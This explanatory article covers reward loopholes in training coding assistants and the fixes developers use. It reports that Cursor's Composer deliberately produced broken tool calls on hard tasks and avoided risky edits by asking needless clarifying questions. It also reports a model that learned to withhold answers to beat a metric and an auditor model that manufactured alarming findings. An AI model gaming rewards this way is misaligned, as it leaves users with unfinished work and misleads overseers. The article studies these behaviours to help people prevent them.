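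## What does a model learn when an outcome carries no penalty, and how is it noticed?

The chatbots that flattered people or kept saying goodbye did so because this earned reward. A model can also raise its average reward by avoiding penalties, so if developers leave one outcome unpenalised, training tends to push the model towards it. This happened twice at Cursor with Composer, the company's coding agent. A completion model has a similar option, because it can always show nothing.

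### Broken tool calls

Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a terminal command, and each call has to follow a set format. At first, Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never brought a negative reward.

They don't give the reward values, but simple ones show the incentive. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success. Trying earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 earned by a discarded failure. On a task with an 80% chance of success, trying earns 0.6, so the model does the work. The break-even point is a 50% chance of success, so the trick appears on hard tasks, where a developer expects some failures anyway.

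Cursor's repair was to keep the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, trying the 30% task is better by 0.6. More generally, if a broken call scores −c, trying pays when

p > (1 − c) / 2

With a penalty of 0.5 for giving up, the model would still do better to give up on tasks where its chance of success is below 25%. With a penalty of 1, it would do better to attempt any task it has some chance of completing.

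An output can become more common even when no training example contains it, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1. When training makes failed attempts less likely, the lost probability goes to other outputs, including broken calls. The effect also depends on the baseline against which rewards are compared. If the baseline is the average reward over all tasks, say 0.2, attempts at the 30% task fall 0.6 below it on average, and training makes the model less likely to attempt that task. If the baseline comes only from valid attempts at the same task, it is −0.4, and the effects of successes and failures cancel out. Training then neither directly favours nor discourages broken calls.

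### Dropping failures in other training runs

Cursor gives no measurements of the broken calls, but a controlled comparison exists for a similar problem. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training models on maths problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. In one run, about 40% of answers initially hit the limit and ended without a result. The team compared three ways to treat them:

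| Treatment of cut-off answers | Share cut off | Accuracy of finished answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as failures | Fell | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Drop them, but count them in the baseline | Fell less | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Drop them entirely | Rose | Rose | Fell |

Overall accuracy is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. If 60% finish and half of those are right, overall accuracy is 30%. If only 50% finish and 55% of those are right, overall accuracy drops to 27.5%, even though the finished answers are more accurate. The Skywork team calls the result in the last row "a form of reward hacking". When the team later allowed about 32,000 tokens, all three treatments gave the same accuracy, and the model trained with cut-off answers counted as failures used fewer tokens.

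In the blog post *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the practitioner kalomaze argues that leaving an outcome out of training puts no pressure on the model to avoid it. The outcome still affects users, because a programmer whose task ends in a broken call is left with unfinished work.

However, penalising a cut-off answer can teach the model something false, because the answer may have been on its way to the right result when it hit the limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that dropping cut-off answers helped when the limit was tight, while penalising them worked better at 32,000 tokens. The two teams' findings differ on tight limits, since Skywork penalised cut-off answers at 8,000 tokens without harming later training.

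Many teams still drop invalid runs. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data, ignores any run in which the agent submitted no answer in time or made no successful tool call. Its stated aim is to stop the model from imitating its own malformed runs early in training, though a negative score would also discourage imitation. In *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a research agent at first faced very little penalty for malformed calls, because the system returned an error message and let the agent carry on. This worked for a model with eight billion parameters, but after about 40 training steps a model half that size often began producing so many malformed calls that training crashed. The team then ended a run at the first malformed call and scored the run as a format violation.

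A useful test for excluding an example is whether the model's output can cause the exclusion. If a tool fails because a server is down, dropping the example is safe, since nothing the model writes makes an outage more likely. If the call fails because the model wrote it badly, the example should count as a failure. Timeouts are harder to classify, since either a slow machine or an endless loop written by the model can cause one.

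### Questions in place of edits

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower that reward, while a question carried no penalty. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but according to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to put off edits never reversed, and editing rates fell steeply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour, but they don't describe the change.

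One possible repair is to score a question by what happens after the user answers it. Suppose a right edit earns +1, a wrong one −1, and asking costs 0.2 for the user's time:

| Request | Right if it edits now | Right after asking | Reward for editing now | Reward for asking, always 0 | Reward for asking, from the later edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 40% | 90% | −0.2 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Clear but difficult | 40% | 45% | −0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
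| Easy | 90% | 90% | +0.8 | 0 | +0.6 |

When a question always scores 0, the model asks about both of the first two requests. When the later edit determines the score, it asks only about the ambiguous one, where the answer helps. A flat penalty of 0.3 per question would stop it from asking about either. Scoring the later edit leaves a loophole, because some users never reply. If the developers drop those conversations, the model can avoid penalties by asking questions that users don't answer, so an unanswered question should carry at least the 0.2 penalty.

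Monitoring can miss this behaviour if it tracks only the share of edits that users keep. Suppose an agent edits code in response to 90 of 100 requests and users keep 54 of the edits, or 60%. After it learns to avoid risky edits, it makes only 50 edits per 100 requests and users keep 40, or 80%. The retention rate has risen, but users now keep 14 fewer edits per 100 requests.

### Do real users expose the trick?

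Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, because the model can exploit every stage that turns user behaviour into a reward. They also argue that hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because real users are trying to get work done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. If the reward captures what users want, they write, raising it makes the model better by definition, and each attempted hack is in effect a bug report.

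The argument holds only if the reward fully captures what users want. Such a reward would contain nothing to exploit, so any successful hack shows that the condition has failed. Both Composer cases involved real users, and the model still learned the tricks. People whose tasks ended in broken calls were presumably annoyed, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so their annoyance couldn't affect the reward. In the other case, the reward encouraged the problem behaviour, and the team discovered it by monitoring what the model did. Users are even less help with sycophancy, because many of them like it.

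Real users provide more evidence to compare with the reward, such as complaints and abandoned tasks, but somebody still has to look at it. A team can also check for loopholes before training by grouping logged outputs by type (edits, questions, broken calls, silence) and comparing their average scores on similar tasks. If broken calls average 0 and edits average −0.4, the team can expect training to favour broken calls. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) begins to formalise this kind of analysis with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

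A reward can fail to penalise false alarms, just as it can fail to penalise silence. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Under their first two rewards, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They changed the reward so that a judge compared two investigations of the same model, but to keep false alarms rare they also had to include models with no hidden bad behaviour. Without those models, reporting that a model had hidden bad behaviour would never be wrong. GitHub's no-edit training examples serve a similar purpose.

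### What a product never shows

In Cursor's published example, its completion model earns a reward of 0 for showing no suggestion. That is the right score when the programmer wanted nothing, but the log looks the same when she would have accepted a suggestion. When a product wrongly shows a suggestion, users reject it and training corrects the mistake, but when it wrongly withholds one, there is no user response to learn from.

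A policy-gradient method offers some protection, because the policy chooses with some randomness and occasionally shows what it would usually withhold. The protection weakens as the model becomes more certain. For a simple choice between showing and staying silent, the average push towards showing is proportional to

π · (1 − π) · (average reward for showing)

where π is the current probability of showing. Suppose users would accept a suggestion 40% of the time, so showing it earns 0.15 on average. At π = 50%, the push is 0.0375. At π = 1%, it is about 0.0015, or 25 times weaker. Cursor's traffic makes up for some of this, since even one display in 10,000 requests would produce 40,000 a day, but those are spread over a huge variety of code.

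A separate filter with a fixed threshold has no such randomness. If it scores a kind of suggestion too low, it hides all suggestions of that kind, and the next filter trains on a log that contains none. Mozannar and colleagues warn that a filter without enough data on a programmer's kind of work can hide useful suggestions. They recommend a keyboard shortcut that reveals what the filter has hidden. Users can then work around the filter's mistakes, but the shortcut only produces data from moments when they already suspected that a suggestion would help.

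The standard remedy is to show a small random share of the suggestions that the filter would hide, and to weight each response by the inverse of its display probability. If N is the number of suggestions generated and eᵢ is the probability that the product would show suggestion *i*, the estimated acceptance rate for all of them is

(1/N) · Σ (1 / eᵢ), summed over the accepted suggestions

Suppose a model generates 10,000 suggestions. The filter passes 6,000, and users accept 2,400 of them. The filter would hide the other 4,000, but the product shows a random 5% of those, or 200. Users accept 40 of the 200.

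| Group | Generated | Shown | Accepted | Weight | Estimated acceptances if all were shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the filter | 6,000 | 6,000 | 2,400 | 1 | 2,400 |
| Hidden unless chosen at random | 4,000 | 200 | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| All | 10,000 | 6,200 | 2,440 | | 3,200 |

The raw acceptance rate is 2,440 / 6,200, or 39%. The weighted rate is 32%. The second row is more useful because it shows a 20% acceptance rate for hidden suggestions, below the 25% display threshold. This means hiding them is right on average, but the evidence isn't quite conclusive, since with only 200 displays the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 26%. Some groups of hidden suggestions, such as those in test files, may also still be worth showing.

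Collecting this information interrupts users, and 160 of the 200 extra displays do so without helping them. At Cursor's example rewards, each extra display loses 0.05 points on average, or 10 points in total, compared with the 900 points that the 6,000 ordinary suggestions earn. The loss would be larger if the hidden suggestions were worse. Showing only 1% of them would reduce it to 2 points, but each acceptance would then count as 100, including any accidental press of Tab. A compromise is to show more of the suggestions that score just below the threshold, where the filter is most likely to be wrong, and very few of the lowest-scoring ones.

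The product has to record each suggestion's display probability at the time, because it can't reconstruct that probability after the filter changes. The experiment also has to include requests that a trigger model blocks before the language model generates anything. If 10% of blocked requests go through at random and the filter then shows 5% of the results it would hide, the display probability is 0.5% and the weight is 200. Suggestions that the product blocks as harmful or insecure should stay out of the experiment.

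When the product has generated a suggestion and hidden it, an easier way to gather evidence is to compare the hidden text with what the programmer types next. If the product hid `sum(prices)` and she types the same thing, the text was right, and the suggestion can't have influenced her. This comparison doesn't show whether she would have wanted the interruption, and it misses suggestions she would have preferred to her own version.

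### Three releases and three rankings

If a model can improve its acceptance rate by staying silent, a higher rate doesn't prove that a new reward is better. GitHub's figures for next edit suggestions, which compare each 2025 release with the model then in use, show how much the choice of measure matters. The last two columns below are products of the published changes. For April, 1.179 × 1.10 = 1.297, or about 30% more acceptances.

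| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Total acceptances | Total hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% | −3% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% | −35% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% | −44% |

November brought the largest improvement in acceptance rate and April the smallest, but the order is reversed for total acceptances. The hide rate fell every time, but showing fewer doubtful suggestions usually lowers it, so it doesn't show which ranking is right. For Cursor's completion model, total acceptances rose by only about 1%.

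These calculations are valid if the published percentages are relative changes, acceptance and hide rates are shares of the suggestions shown, and both models had equal opportunities to make suggestions. GitHub doesn't state the first two conditions. The third is a reasonable assumption in a randomised comparison, but it may not hold, because withholding a suggestion can create new opportunities to make one, as it did at JetBrains. Counting acceptances per user avoids this problem if the company assigns users to each model at random.

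Even with correct totals, judging a release can require deciding how many unwanted suggestions one acceptance is worth. Suppose users of the old model accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions shown. Under the April changes, they would accept 89 more and leave 90 more unaccepted, so the release is worthwhile if an acceptance helps at least as much as an unwanted suggestion hurts. Under the November changes, they would lose about 13 acceptances and avoid 232 unwanted suggestions, which is worthwhile unless an acceptance is worth more than about 17 unwanted suggestions. In Cursor's example, an acceptance is worth three, so both releases are worthwhile. The May release doesn't require this judgement, because it reduced unwanted suggestions without losing acceptances.

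### Finding out which reward works better

A team can compare two rewards, such as a full and a reduced penalty for ignored suggestions, by training a model with each from the same starting point and randomly assigning users to one of the two models in an A/B test. GitHub tests its best candidate models on a small percentage of real requests. If it assigns models by request rather than by user, one person may see both, and the test won't measure slower effects such as a loss of trust.

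An A/B test that counts only acceptances has the same weakness as a reward based on acceptances. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain reports that Cursor tracks several measures and looks for consistent movement across them. The company finds that live tests catch agent work that looks right to an automatic grader but feels worse to a developer. Several measures can still improve together if an agent attempts only easy edits, so at least one should count useful results per request, including requests where the agent did nothing.

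Selecting among candidate models is also a form of optimisation. GitHub tried nearly thirty candidates in the summer of 2025 before one was good enough to replace the May model. If a team tests thirty models that are no better than the current one, and each has a 5% chance of looking better by luck, one or two will probably appear to win. Repeating the test on the winner with new users guards against this, but not against a model that really does raise the measure without helping anyone.

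Task outcomes are harder to game. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has open-source developers describe each task before they start, then randomly allows or forbids AI for that task and compares completion times. A product team could randomise the two models in the same way and check that the finished code works. The method is expensive, as METR's second study paid its 57 developers $50 an hour. METR also says that recruiting and keeping participants has become harder as more developers use coding agents. Developers should be more willing to take part in a comparison of two assistants, since nobody has to work without one, but changing the reward may make much less difference than allowing or forbidding AI. Mozannar and colleagues call for a study of this general kind, because testing their filter on old logs can't show whether programmers would get more done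 with it.

A team can use a small sample of explicit labels to learn things that clicks and completion times don't show. It could pick moments at random, including those when the product showed no suggestion, and ask programmers later in the day whether the suggestion would have been welcome. If 60% of 300 answers are favourable for one model and 52% of 300 for another, the eight-point difference has a margin of error of about eight points. With 1,000 answers for each model, the margin is about four. These samples are too small to detect a 1% improvement, but they could show that half the decisions to show nothing were mistakes, which the team couldn't learn from an acceptance log of any size.
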